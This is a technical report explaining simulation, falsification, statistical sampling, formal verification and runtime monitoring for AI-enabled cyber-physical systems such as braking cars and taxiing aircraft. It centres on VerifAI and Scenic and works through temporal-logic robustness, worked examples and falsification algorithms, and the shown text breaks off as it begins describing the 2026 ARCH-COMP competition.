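# Toolkits for assuring AI-based cyber-physical systems: simulation, falsification, monitoring and formal verification

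## What the toolkits are for and what each method can show

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software, such as a car with cruise control, a drone, or an insulin pump that doses from a glucose sensor. It is AI-enabled when engineers have trained at least one of its software components on data instead of writing it by hand, usually the component that perceives the surroundings or the one that chooses the control action. Assurance toolkits are software packages that help engineers find out whether the whole system behaves safely. This report refers most often to VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley. The field relies on automated search for failures in simulation, statistical estimates from many simulated runs, mathematical proof, and checks while the system operates. These methods support different conclusions, so what it means to claim that a system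 is safe depends on which method supports the claim.

### A car that must brake

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses an automatic emergency braking system as its running example. The perception component consists of a camera that films the road ahead and a neural network that classifies what is in the picture. A controller takes the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle and regulates acceleration and braking. The plant, which is the engineering term for the thing under control, is the vehicle with its transmission. The obstacle, the road and the light are part of the environment. More elaborate vehicles also have a planner between perception and control, which chooses the motion that the controller carries out.

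Systems very different from cars have the same parts. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, describes an artificial pancreas in which the plant is the patient's body, the sensor reads glucose under the skin, the controller commands an insulin pump, and meals come from the environment.

All these parts run in a closed loop, so each action changes what the system senses next. If the network misses the obstacle in one image, the car can brake late and still be moving fast when the next image shows the obstacle closer. But a miss lasting a tenth of a second at long range can have no effect on the outcome. Distinguishing these cases requires running the whole loop, so a score for the network alone is a poor predictor of collisions.

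A trace is the record of one run. For a simulator, Dreossi and colleagues define it as a list of times with the system's state and input at each, where the simulator computes every state from the one before. A specification is a requirement precise enough for a program to decide whether a trace meets it. Their example requires the distance to the obstacle to stay above 5 metres throughout the run. A program can also compute the margin by which a trace meets or misses the requirement. Here, the margin is the smallest value of "distance minus 5" during the run, so a car whose closest distance is 7 metres scores +2 and one whose closest distance is 4 metres scores −1. The field calls this margin robustness, though the term does not refer here to resistance to disturbance.

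No car can meet such a requirement everywhere (on sheet ice, for instance), so developers declare an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed, including limits on weather, place, time of day and type of road. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should provide evidence that the vehicle operates safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver.

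### Three difficulties

Engineers have tested and verified control software for decades. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the toolkit of the same name, gives three reasons why learned components make this harder.

Perception is hard to specify formally. The braking requirement is easy to write because distance is a number. Requiring the network to recognise every obstacle is harder, because someone would have to define, in terms of pixels, which images contain one. VerifAI avoids this problem by checking the closed loop against a requirement on the whole system, without a separate specification for the network. This is sensible, but the result applies only to that combination of network, controller and vehicle, and the system must be checked again if any of them changes.

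Learned components are also high-dimensional. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits, and the network that processes it also has a complicated structure. VerifAI therefore searches over semantic features, such as the positions and types of the cars on the road, and a simulator or renderer turns each choice into an image. Engineers build learned components more by changing the training data than by editing code, and the tools must fit that way of working.

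The difficulty extends beyond cameras. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared eight control systems, each built once with a conventional controller and once with a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). In six of the eight, the learned version had more blocks in its design diagram and more connections between them, though a lane-keeping system shrank from 604 blocks to 210. Counting blocks is a crude measure and gives little indication of how hard it is to analyse the network inside one of them.

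Another difficulty is that nobody can list everything in the environment. In city traffic, the designer does not know how many cars and people will be present, let alone what they intend. Dreossi and colleagues remark that developers often use AI precisely to cope with this complexity. Designers can still write down their assumptions about the environment, which VerifAI takes as a program in Scenic, a language for describing distributions over scenes.

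Assurance has become harder as the learned components have grown. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose models of language, images and action. They point out that information passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical action, and that uncertainty or meaning can be lost at each boundary, so a strong benchmark result for one model does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. Formally verifying such models directly is very hard because of their scale and the difficulty of specifying what they should do. They propose concentrating proof on components and interfaces whose correct behavior can be specified.

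### What each method can conclude

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan compare the two oldest tasks, verification and falsification. Both start from a model of the closed loop, a set of starting states and a set of possible inputs. Verification looks for a proof that *every* starting state and input yields behaviour that meets the specification. Falsification looks for a counterexample, which is a run from *one* starting state and input that violates the specification. Both are usually best-effort searches, so the system may still be safe when a verifier finds no proof, and it may still be unsafe when a falsifier finds no counterexample. Estimating how often failures occur and monitoring a system in operation are separate tasks.

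| Method | What it examines | What a result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Simulated runs, usually steered towards a violation | A failure exists in the simulator | Whether the physical system fails in the same way; how common the failure is |
| Statistical sampling | Simulated runs drawn from a stated distribution | The failure probability lies below some bound, at a stated confidence | Whether the distribution matches real conditions |
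| Formal verification | A mathematical model, in every case its assumptions cover | No covered case violates the specification | Whether the real system satisfies the assumptions |
| Runtime monitoring | The run in progress | Whether this run has violated a requirement or an assumption so far | All other runs; anything the sensors do not measure |

A counterexample is the easiest of these to trust, because anyone with the simulator can replay it, and the easiest to act on. It doesn't show how often the system fails. In the VerifAI paper, a learned controller for a cart that balances a pole failed in 38 of 1,000 sampled configurations, with a reward function guiding the sampling. The 3.8% rate can't be taken as the failure probability, because a guided search concentrates its runs where failures look likely.

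Estimating a failure probability requires a model of how likely each disturbance is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines the failure probability as the chance that a disturbance drawn from that model leads to a violation. "Black-box" means that the method only feeds inputs to the system and observes what happens. Suppose that 1,000 independent runs all pass. A system with failure probability *p* would pass them all with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The runs therefore support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and no finite number of runs would bring the bound to zero.

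A proof can rule out violations of a property, but only for the model of the system. Soundness makes a proof worth having. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". A sound verifier may still return "unknown" or report a violation that does not exist; one that does neither is called complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound tool can approve a dangerous design, while an incomplete one wastes an engineer's time. The usual obstacle is scale. Corso and colleagues noted that small networks can be analysed formally but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large, so black-box testing is often the only feasible option for big systems.

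A sound verifier's proof applies to the model it analysed and does not automatically carry over to the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates this with the arithmetic of neural networks. Verifiers analyse a network as if it were computed at full precision, whereas deployed hardware and software round numbers in their own ways. The paper exploits this difference to build networks that provably mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. One such network behaves as proved in some deployments but swaps its output classes in another. Because these networks were designed to mislead verifiers, the result does not show how often ordinary networks go wrong.

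Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the general rule that a real system meets a guarantee if its model meets the corresponding guarantee and the assumptions connecting the model to the real system and its environment are true. Without the second condition, the guarantee is established only for the model. For the braking car, those assumptions might include a minimum grip between tyre and road, a maximum camera delay and a maximum error in the estimated distance. The researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They found that papers frequently underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state any about neural components, even though the learned parts are where an engineer most needs to know what to check.

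A runtime monitor can check some assumptions during operation. It could compare the measured camera delay with the limit assumed in the proof, or evaluate the 5-metre requirement as the car drives. It covers only a single run, but it observes the real car rather than a simulation. However, it depends on measurements. If the monitor gets its distance estimates from the same camera and network as the controller, neither will detect an obstacle that the network misses.

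### The work as a loop

Since no method covers another's gap completely, engineers use them in a cycle. For the braking car it would go roughly like this:

1. Specify: write the 5-metre requirement and the operational design domain.
2. Model: connect the controller and the network to a simulator, and describe the scenes to try.
3. Search: look for runs in which the car comes too close.
4. Diagnose: find out what the failing runs share, perhaps a low sun or an obstacle of an unusual colour.
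5. Redesign: retrain the network on such cases, or make the controller brake earlier.
6. Prove what can be proved, for instance that the controller stops in time whenever the distance estimate is accurate to within a metre.
7. Monitor: check that assumption, and others like it, on the road.
8. Argue: set out the evidence and its gaps in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

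The search starts again after a redesign or when a monitor reports an unexpected condition. VerifAI covers the early and middle stages. The user supplies a system that can be simulated, a model of its environment and a property to check. The toolkit can then find traces that violate the property, collect them in a table for diagnosis, use them to generate more training data, or search for better parameters. It treats the simulator as a black box and does not prove the system correct. Zheng and colleagues want the methods to inform one another in more ways, with formal constraints guiding the tests, counterexamples correcting the formal models, and test results setting the thresholds of runtime monitors. This is a research agenda, and much of it has yet to be built.

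### Where the tools came from

The search methods predate the concern with AI and grew out of research on hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns a heater on while the room temperature drifts. In 2011, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented *S-TaLiRo*, a tool for models built in Simulink, the graphical environment that many car and aircraft engineers use to design control software. A sampler proposes an input signal, Simulink simulates it, and an analyser computes the robustness of the trace, which the sampler uses to choose the next signal. On a test problem with ten rooms, four heaters and 3,360 discrete modes, S-TaLiRo found a run with robustness −0.429, in which a room became colder than the specification allowed. If time runs out before the tool finds a violation, it returns the least robust trace it has found, which at least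 shows where the margin is thin. Breach, another toolbox from that period, could compute robustness but at the time could not falsify arbitrary Simulink models. Verimag, the French laboratory that hosts Breach's page, now lists falsification among its uses. Alexandre Donzé, who wrote Breach, was one of the three researchers behind the braking-car paper, which used Breach for its search and, by its own account, was the first to falsify requirements of this kind for closed-loop systems with learned components.

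DARPA, the US military's research agency, provided funding and a shared agenda for this work. When DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy programme, it argued that existing safety standards assumed a human operator and a system that stops learning once deployed. It added that proving safety by road trials alone would take millions of trials and perhaps decades, and that simulation offered "very little confidence" about rare, severe events. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, the programme's goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional assurance case at design time and keep monitoring and updating it in operation, supported by publicly available tools. VerifAI, which the programme partly funded, appeared in 2019 and was still built around simulation. Guided search partly answers DARPA's objection because it can find rare failures that random driving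 would miss, but it does not measure how rare they are. The entry for UC Berkeley's *VerifAI* on the programme's tools portal lists later studies, including the redesign of an aircraft taxiing system and a comparison of simulated with physical road tests.

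## How requirements and environments are written for the tools

Before a tool can search for failures, an engineer has to write a requirement that a program can score on any trace and describe the environments to test. The requirement is usually a temporal logic formula. The environments can be described by a list of numerical ranges or, in VerifAI, by a Scenic program. The search can find only failures that violate the formula and occur under the conditions described.

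### Requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Engineers mostly need "always", written G for "globally", and "eventually", written F. Each can have a time window in seconds. G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120) holds if the speed is at most 120 at every moment of the first 20 seconds. F[0,10] (speed ≥ 50) holds if the speed is at least 50 at some moment in the first 10 seconds.

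Two dialects are common. Metric temporal logic, the default in VerifAI, puts time windows on statements that are true or false at each moment. Signal temporal logic, which Breach uses, builds those statements from numerical signals such as speed or distance. The difference is small in practice, because tools for either dialect can compute a trace's robustness. They work from the inside of the formula outwards:

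| Formula | When it holds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| *h* ≥ 0 | The quantity *h* is not negative at that moment | The value of *h* |
| not A | A fails | The robustness of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] A | A holds at every moment from *a* to *b* | The minimum of A's robustness over the window |
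| F[a,b] A | A holds at some moment from *a* to *b* | The maximum of A's robustness over the window |

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies these rules to AT1, a requirement from the ARCH-COMP competition for falsification tools. The system is a Simulink model of a car with an automatic transmission that starts at rest and drives for 50 seconds. AT1, the first formula above, says that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The inner condition becomes 120 − speed, which is negative exactly when the car is too fast. "Always" takes the minimum of that quantity over the window, so the robustness is 120 minus the peak speed in the first 20 seconds.

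In one run, the driver applies full throttle at first and none later. The speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window, which gives a robustness of about +0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly after the twentieth second, but the run still satisfies the requirement because the window has ended by then. In a second run, with full throttle throughout, the speed peaks at 120.2 inside the window and the robustness is about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample.

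A pass or fail result alone would not guide a search algorithm towards a violation, since a peak of 119.6 and a peak of 60 both pass. Robustness turns the search into a minimisation problem. For AT1, the algorithm adjusts ten numbers (seven points on the throttle curve and three on the brake curve) to push robustness below zero.

Operators can also be nested. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) needed a requirement for aircraft that start up to 8 metres from the centreline of a runway. They wrote, in effect, F[0,10] G (deviation ≤ 1.5), which means that within 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then stay there. For each moment in the first 10 seconds, "always" gives 1.5 minus the largest deviation from then on, and "eventually" takes the highest of these values. The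 largest remaining deviation can't increase as time passes, so the tenth second always gives the highest value. An aircraft whose largest deviation from then on is 1.1 metres scores +0.4, however far from the centreline it started.

Under these rules, the choice of units can affect the search when a requirement mixes them. For example, a run might satisfy "distance above 5 metres and speed below 120 km/h" with 2 metres and 10 km/h to spare. The smaller margin is 2, so the search will favour runs with a shorter distance. If the engineer records distance in centimetres, the margins become 200 and 10, and the search will favour runs with a higher speed. The verdict on each run stays the same, but the tool may find different failures or take longer to find any.

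Joining requirements with "and" also gives them all the same rank, which is wrong for driving. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo vehicle that swerved out of its lane because a scooter rider had fallen onto the road ahead. Under "avoid collisions and keep your lane", swerving and hitting the rider both count as failures. *ScenicRules* instead uses a rulebook, a graph that records which requirements outrank which. Each violated requirement adds 2^*m* to the run's error value, where *m* is the number of requirements ranked below it. In the paper's four-requirement example, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision alone adds more to the error value than the other three violations together.

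### Environments as Scenic programs

Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2018) introduced Scenic, a language for designing and analysing perception systems. Running a Scenic program several times produces different scenes of the same kind.

The example here comes from Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. This shortened version uses the syntax of Scenic 3, and its last line is an extra constraint for illustration:

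```
ego = new Car at (38.6, 183.9),
    with behavior DriveTo((40, 225.2))

ped = new Pedestrian at (19.8, 225.7),
    with behavior Hesitate(),
    with hesitateTime Range(1, 3),
    with walkDistance Range(4, 7),
    with startDelay Range(7, 15)

require ped.startDelay + ped.walkDistance < 20
```

Here `ego` is the vehicle under test. `DriveTo` and `Hesitate` are behaviours, short routines elsewhere in the code that control what each agent does over time. `Range(7, 15)` makes every value between 7 and 15 equally likely. The pedestrian waits 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres at 1 metre per second, and then stands still for 1 to 3 seconds. Because the pedestrian walks 1 metre per second, adding the delay and the distance gives the time in seconds at which the pedestrian stops. The last line keeps only the scenes in which the pedestrian stops within the first 20 seconds.

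Scenic enforces such constraints by rejection sampling, as its *Scene Generation* page explains. It draws all the random values, checks the constraints, and draws all the values again if any constraint fails. For example, a delay of 14.5 seconds with a walk of 6.5 metres puts the stop at 21 seconds, so Scenic would reject that draw. It rejects about one draw in twelve in this program.

The method accepts any constraint that a program can check, but it is slow when few draws satisfy the constraints and never finishes when none can. Scenic saves time by ruling out some impossible regions in advance, and VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page gives a default limit of 2,000 attempts per scene. Users can also write soft constraints, which Scenic enforces only with a stated probability.

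Constraints change how likely values are, as well as which values can occur. In the pedestrian program, delays above 13 seconds make up a quarter of the raw draws but only about 18% of the accepted ones, because long delays are the most likely to break the rule. A failure probability estimated from these runs therefore applies to the distribution that remains after the constraints.

A fixed distribution suits random sampling but not a search that learns from earlier runs, which has to change how it picks values as it goes. In the taxiing study, Fremont and colleagues therefore added external parameters to Scenic. Replacing `Range(7, 15)` with `VerifaiRange(7, 15)` lets VerifAI choose the delay. VerifAI picks all the external values first, Scenic then draws the rest at random, and the constraint check comes last. One program can use both methods, for example by drawing the colours of two cars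 from a realistic distribution while an optimiser sets the distance between them.

According to Scenic's documentation, VerifAI spreads the external values evenly over their range by default. An engineer can instead select an adaptive algorithm, which uses the score of each run to move towards values that score badly. An engineer who suspects which values cause failures can also supply a starting distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on 10. The share of failing runs then doesn't estimate the failure probability, as with the cart and pole.

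### Features instead of pixels

The pedestrian program leaves only three semantic features free to vary, and the simulator generates every image from them. A search over pixels would involve far more values and would have to keep successive frames consistent as the car moved.

Searching over features such as the time of day and the weather finds failures in conditions that can actually occur, whereas researchers can often fool an image classifier by changing individual pixels in ways that no camera would record. In the taxiing study, this search helped reveal that the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors on clear afternoons. It is much easier for an engineer to start looking for a cause from "2 pm, no clouds" than from a list of altered pixels.

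The drawback is that the simulator has to render each feature correctly. Fremont and colleagues noticed that their flight simulator, X-Plane, seemed to draw rain only once the rain setting reached about 25%, so they started their range there. Otherwise, a test at 10% would have been recorded as rainy even though the camera images showed a dry runway.

### One test from start to finish

VerifAI's four main modules are the feature space, the samplers that choose points in it, the monitor that scores the result, and the error table. The pedestrian study shows how they work together.

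The feature space consisted of the three ranges in the program. For one test, the sampler drew a delay of 10.54 seconds, a walk of 4.50 metres and a pause of 2.67 seconds. These values went to LGSVL, a driving simulator in which the researchers had rebuilt part of a Californian test site. The simulated car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

VerifAI runs as a server, separate from the simulator. It waits for the simulator's client to open a network connection, sends it a configuration, and receives a trace in return. To attach a new simulator, a user has to write only the client. When agents follow Scenic behaviours, current versions of VerifAI connect to the simulator through Scenic instead.

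The monitor then scored the trace against G (distance > 2.5 m), where the distance runs from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The closest approach was 2.23 metres, so the robustness was −0.27 and VerifAI stored the test in the error table. Each row of that table is a counterexample and each column a feature. The researchers had VerifAI keep the passing runs too, in a second table. Three of the tests look like this:

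| Delay (s) | Walk (m) | Pause (s) | Robustness | Stored in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | −0.27 | error table |
| 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | −0.59 | error table |
| 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | +3.35 | safe table |

About 26 of the 1,294 tests (2%) ended up in the error table. Fremont and colleagues plotted the results and saw no simple relation between the pedestrian's timing and the failures. They concluded that a few hand-picked tests could not have revealed the pattern.

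The table is also the starting point for repair. For features with a natural order, such as speed, VerifAI can run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failures vary most. For unordered features, such as car type, it lists the values that recur. To retrain a network, the user can draw failing cases from the table at random, pick those most similar to one another, or generate new ones from the principal components. The original toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues offers all three methods.

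The word "monitor" is a little misleading here, because this module scores simulated runs and is separate from a runtime monitor in the vehicle. The threshold for a violation should also suit the values the monitor returns. The example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* guide counts a run as a violation when the monitor returns less than 0.5, which works for a monitor that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the monitor returned robustness in metres, the same threshold would count a run that met the requirement by 40 centimetres as a violation.

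### What later versions add

The 2019 version of VerifAI checked one requirement at a time. The toolkit's *Multi-Objective Falsification* page describes a monitor that returns several scores at once, a graph of priorities like the rulebook above, and a search algorithm for multiple objectives. VerifAI can now also run simulations in parallel, using five worker processes by default.

Scenic has changed more. The pedestrian study relied on a prototype for its moving agents, and version 2.0 made behaviours a regular part of the language. Versions before 3.0 treated every object as a box seen from above, so a scene could not have a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, and they ignored whether one object hid another. Version 3.0 works in three dimensions, with exact shapes, and traces lines of sight. This helps with scenes like the one Dreossi and colleagues rebuilt from a 2017 crash in Tempe,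 Arizona, where two lanes of stopped traffic hid the colliding cars from each other until just before impact.

These changes break old programs. The original pedestrian program, for instance, writes its ranges as `(7, 15)` and creates objects without `new`, so it must be rewritten to run in Scenic 3. Some examples on VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* page are also dated. Several require the 2018 release of the Webots simulator, and two reinforcement-learning examples are hard to run, according to the page, because they depend on an outdated package. Scenic and VerifAI are still used together. In *ScenicRules*, Chang and colleagues use `VerifaiRange` for the speeds of two cars at an intersection, the braking force, and the distance at which the tested car starts to brake.

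### What the different tools cover

Few tools attempt every task in the table. Breach and S-TaLiRo began with control models in Simulink. S-TaLiRo's Python successor, Ψ-TaLiRo, described in *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), is designed to let users swap the optimiser, the robustness calculation and the system under test. NNV (Tran and colleagues, 2020) is instead meant for proofs. It bases them on sets that contain everything a neural network, or a loop with a network in it, can do from a given set of inputs. A dash in the table means that the developers do not present the task as one of the tool's purposes.

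| Tool | Simulation | Search for violations | Proof | Scoring of traces | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifAI | External simulators | Over feature ranges or Scenic programs | – | Temporal logic or the user's own code | From the error table |
| Breach | Simulink models | Several optimisers | – | Signal temporal logic, also on recorded data | – |
| S-TaLiRo | Simulink models or user-defined functions | For the least robust run | – | Temporal logic | – |
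| Ψ-TaLiRo | Any system the user connects | Exchangeable optimisers | – | Exchangeable monitors | – |
| NNV | – | – | Networks and closed loops | – | – |

The first four tools overlap heavily. VerifAI's advantages are that it handles scenes with many objects and can use failures to produce new training data, so an engineer with a Simulink model and numerical inputs has little reason to prefer it. Only NNV offers proof, and its documentation now also describes weaker, probabilistic guarantees. None of the five is designed to assemble an assurance case, so engineers have to build one elsewhere from the results.

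### Wrong requirements and missing features

The 2.5-metre rule in the pedestrian study is measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, so it counts some harmless passes as violations. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its side is only 0.95 metres away. A pedestrian whose centre is 2.4 metres from the car's centre breaks the rule both when standing 30 centimetres in front of the bumper and when standing almost a metre and a half from the side. The threshold is conservative, since the farthest part of the body, a front corner, is about 2.3 metres from the centre. But the error table then mixes near-collisions with harmless passes, and retraining on it would treat them alike. Fremont and colleagues planned to measure from surface to surface in later work.

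The way a rule is scored can change which run looks worse. If one car comes a metre too close to another vehicle at a single moment, and a second car is 30 centimetres too close at ten recorded moments, the first scores worse when only the worst moment counts, as in ordinary robustness (1 against 0.3), but the second scores worse when the violations are summed (3 against 1). Chang and colleagues implement both versions for keeping clear of vehicles and warn that the choice can alter an evaluation's outcome. They also had to fix their score for leaving the road, which originally measured how much of the car's area was off the road. That number stops growing once the whole car is off, so a car just past the kerb scored the same as one far from the road, and they added a term for distance to separate the two.

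A reviewer can't always tell from the formula alone whether a requirement is correct. One example in VerifAI's documentation is `G(collisioncone0 & collisioncone1 & collisioncone2)`. Read literally, it requires the car to be in collision with three traffic cones at all times. It makes sense only if each signal is true when there is *no* collision. That depends on the code that connects the simulator, so the reviewer has to read that code as well.

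Engineers often lack a precise requirement. A paper on industrial control systems, co-written by Seshia, one of VerifAI's designers, describes their requirements as often imprecise, changing or unknown, and proposes extracting them from the model. The engineer supplies a template with a blank, such as "the speed always stays below ___", and the tool fills the blank from simulated traces. A falsifier then looks for a run that violates the resulting requirement, and if it finds one, the tool corrects the requirement. Ernst (2020), in *ARCH-COMP 2020*, lists this kind of requirement mining among Breach's functions. Mined requirements are useful for documentation, but they describe what the model does, including its faults, so someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

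Omitted features are harder to notice, because nothing in the results points to them. In one of the experiments in the VerifAI paper, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. When the vehicle was orange, the network failed to detect the cones, and the car changed lanes too late and crashed. The search could find this failure only because the researchers had made the vehicle's colour a feature; if the vehicle had always been grey, the network might have passed every test.

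The range set for a feature matters as much as the choice of feature. VerifAI's guide sets up a similar test and gives the vehicle's colour as three intervals, 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.75, and 0 to 0.5. If these are the usual red, green and blue values, the middle of the range is a brownish orange and no bright blue vehicle can appear.

Leaving something out can be reasonable when evidence supports it. The taxiing researchers varied a tyre mark on the runway, found that it had a negligible effect, and dropped it. The pedestrian study instead fixed several things to make the tests easier to repeat on a real track. Its pedestrian always starts from the same spot and walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second. None of the 1,294 tests includes a running child or a second person behind the first, so the 98% pass rate is not evidence of how the car would respond to either.

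## Counterexamples found by guided simulation

Falsification tools look for failures by minimising robustness. Let *x* stand for everything the engineer allows to vary, such as the pedestrian's three timings or the ten throttle and brake values in AT1 (the 20-second speed limit), and let ρ(*x*) be the robustness of the resulting run. The tool can stop as soon as it finds an *x* that makes ρ(*x*) negative, because that *x* is a counterexample even if ρ(*x*) is not at its minimum.

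### Why the minimum is hard to find

Most tools treat the simulator as a black box, so they can evaluate ρ only by running simulations. As a function of the input, ρ is rarely smooth. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this partly to the nested minimums and maximums in the robustness rules. Under "always", for example, only the worst moment of a run counts, and a small change to the input can shift that moment from 3 seconds into the run to 15. The slope of ρ then changes abruptly, which makes it unreliable for any method that follows slopes.

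Requirements about gears are harder still. AT51, from the same competition as AT1, requires a car that shifts into first gear to stay there for 2.5 seconds. Because gears are whole numbers, robustness stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, across wide regions of the input space, where it can't be used to choose a search direction. A neural network in the loop can also make robustness jump suddenly, because a slight change in the scene may affect whether the network detects an obstacle.

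The function can also have many local minima. A search that only accepts lower values may get stuck at one where the function is still positive and use its remaining simulations there.

That budget is often small. ARIsTEO, a tool built on S-TaLiRo, is meant for models that take hours to simulate once (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). At one hour each, 1,500 simulations run one after another would take about two months. Researchers therefore compare falsifiers mainly by how many simulations each one needs.

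### Choosing the next test

The simplest method draws *x* at random, runs the simulator and repeats. If a fraction *f* of the allowed inputs causes a failure, finding one takes 1/*f* simulations on average. Random sampling needed about 8 simulations to violate AT2, a limit on the same car's engine speed, but found no violation of AT1 in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each. Full throttle without braking takes the car only 0.2 above AT1's limit, so only the tiny fraction of inputs with several values close to their extremes at once can cause a failure.

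Random draws also leave clusters and gaps. Halton sampling avoids them with a fixed sequence that keeps splitting the largest gaps. For one feature, the sequence is 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on. For a pedestrian's delay of 7 to 15 seconds, this gives 11, 9, 13, 8 and 12 seconds. A second feature uses thirds instead of halves (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9), so the two don't follow the same sequence. Dreossi and colleagues found this method effective for falsification and included it in VerifAI.

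Unlike these two methods, cross-entropy sampling uses the scores of earlier runs. It starts from a broad distribution over the features, runs a batch of tests, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and adjusts the distribution to make similar tests more likely. If the worst five of twenty pedestrian tests have delays between 10 and 12 seconds, the next batch will draw most of its delays from that range. However, the distribution can narrow around the first low-robustness region it finds and miss others. Dreossi and colleagues similarly report that, for retraining, samplers that use feedback are efficient at producing similar counterexamples, while those without feedback are better suited to producing a more varied set.

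Bayesian optimisation keeps a statistical model of ρ, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty for every untried input. Suppose one candidate has a predicted robustness of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The second is the better test because zero is only 1.3 standard deviations below its prediction, compared with five for the first. After simulating the chosen input, the method updates the model and chooses the next one. The usual model assumes that similar inputs give similar robustness, which is false where robustness has kinks or jumps. Part-X, an algorithm in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, reduces this problem by dividing the input space into regions and fitting a separate model in each.

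Surrogate methods replace the simulator itself for most of the search:

1. Run the real simulator a few times and record inputs and outputs.
2. Fit a fast approximate model, the surrogate, to these records.
3. Search the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement.
4. Run that input on the real simulator. If it fails there too, it is a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, add the new run to the records, refit the surrogate and search again.

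A false alarm wastes only one real simulation, and the check in step 4 keeps the surrogate's errors out of the results. In the competition, ARIsTEO's surrogate was a linear formula that predicted each output from its last two values and two earlier inputs. FlexiFal uses a decision tree that predicts robustness directly from the input. Once FlexiFal has found one counterexample, finding many more takes little extra time on most problems, according to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025).

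FReaK converts the recorded measurements into a larger set of quantities that change almost linearly over time. A solver can then compute the least robust of all the trajectories the surrogate can reach, whereas the other tools only sample trajectories.

Using a surrogate that fits the system poorly can be worse than using none. Requirement AT6b requires the car's speed to stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. In 2026, when teams could choose the shape of the input signals, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials and ARIsTEO in none, possibly because its surrogate, a linear formula, approximates gear changes poorly.

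### VerifAI's first counterexamples

A search of this kind found the crash in which a neural network missed traffic cones in front of a broken-down orange car. The tested car follows its lane with a conventional line detector, and the network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate drops below 15 metres, the car changes lanes. The car was required to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the new lane.

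Dreossi and colleagues let the sampler vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the broken-down car's colour, and the tested car's cruising speed and reaction time. Robustness guided the search to the scene that ended in the crash.

The result is convincing evidence that the simulated system failed, but weaker evidence of why, because the search changed several features at once. Repeating the scene with only the colour changed would show whether colour caused the failure. Dreossi and colleagues write that robustness-guided samplers found such scenes efficiently, but for this example they give neither the number of simulations nor a comparison with random sampling.

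For the cart-pole example, Dreossi and colleagues trained a neural network controller for 100,000 episodes. They then varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed if the cart moved too far or the pole leaned too much, with limits close to the 2.4 metres and 12 degrees used in training. It failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations, although it had seemed robust.

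The paper's text describes sampling these configurations with guidance from the training reward, but the figure's caption describes them as randomly sampled. If the caption is right, 3.8% is a fair estimate of the share of configurations that fail.

### The 2026 competition

The two VerifAI examples show that guided search can find failures, but not which method finds them fastest. The best available comparison is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. Teams tried to violate each requirement in ten trials, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. They could choose the shape of the input signals in one format, while the rules fixed it in the other, usually as a signal that changes only at set times.

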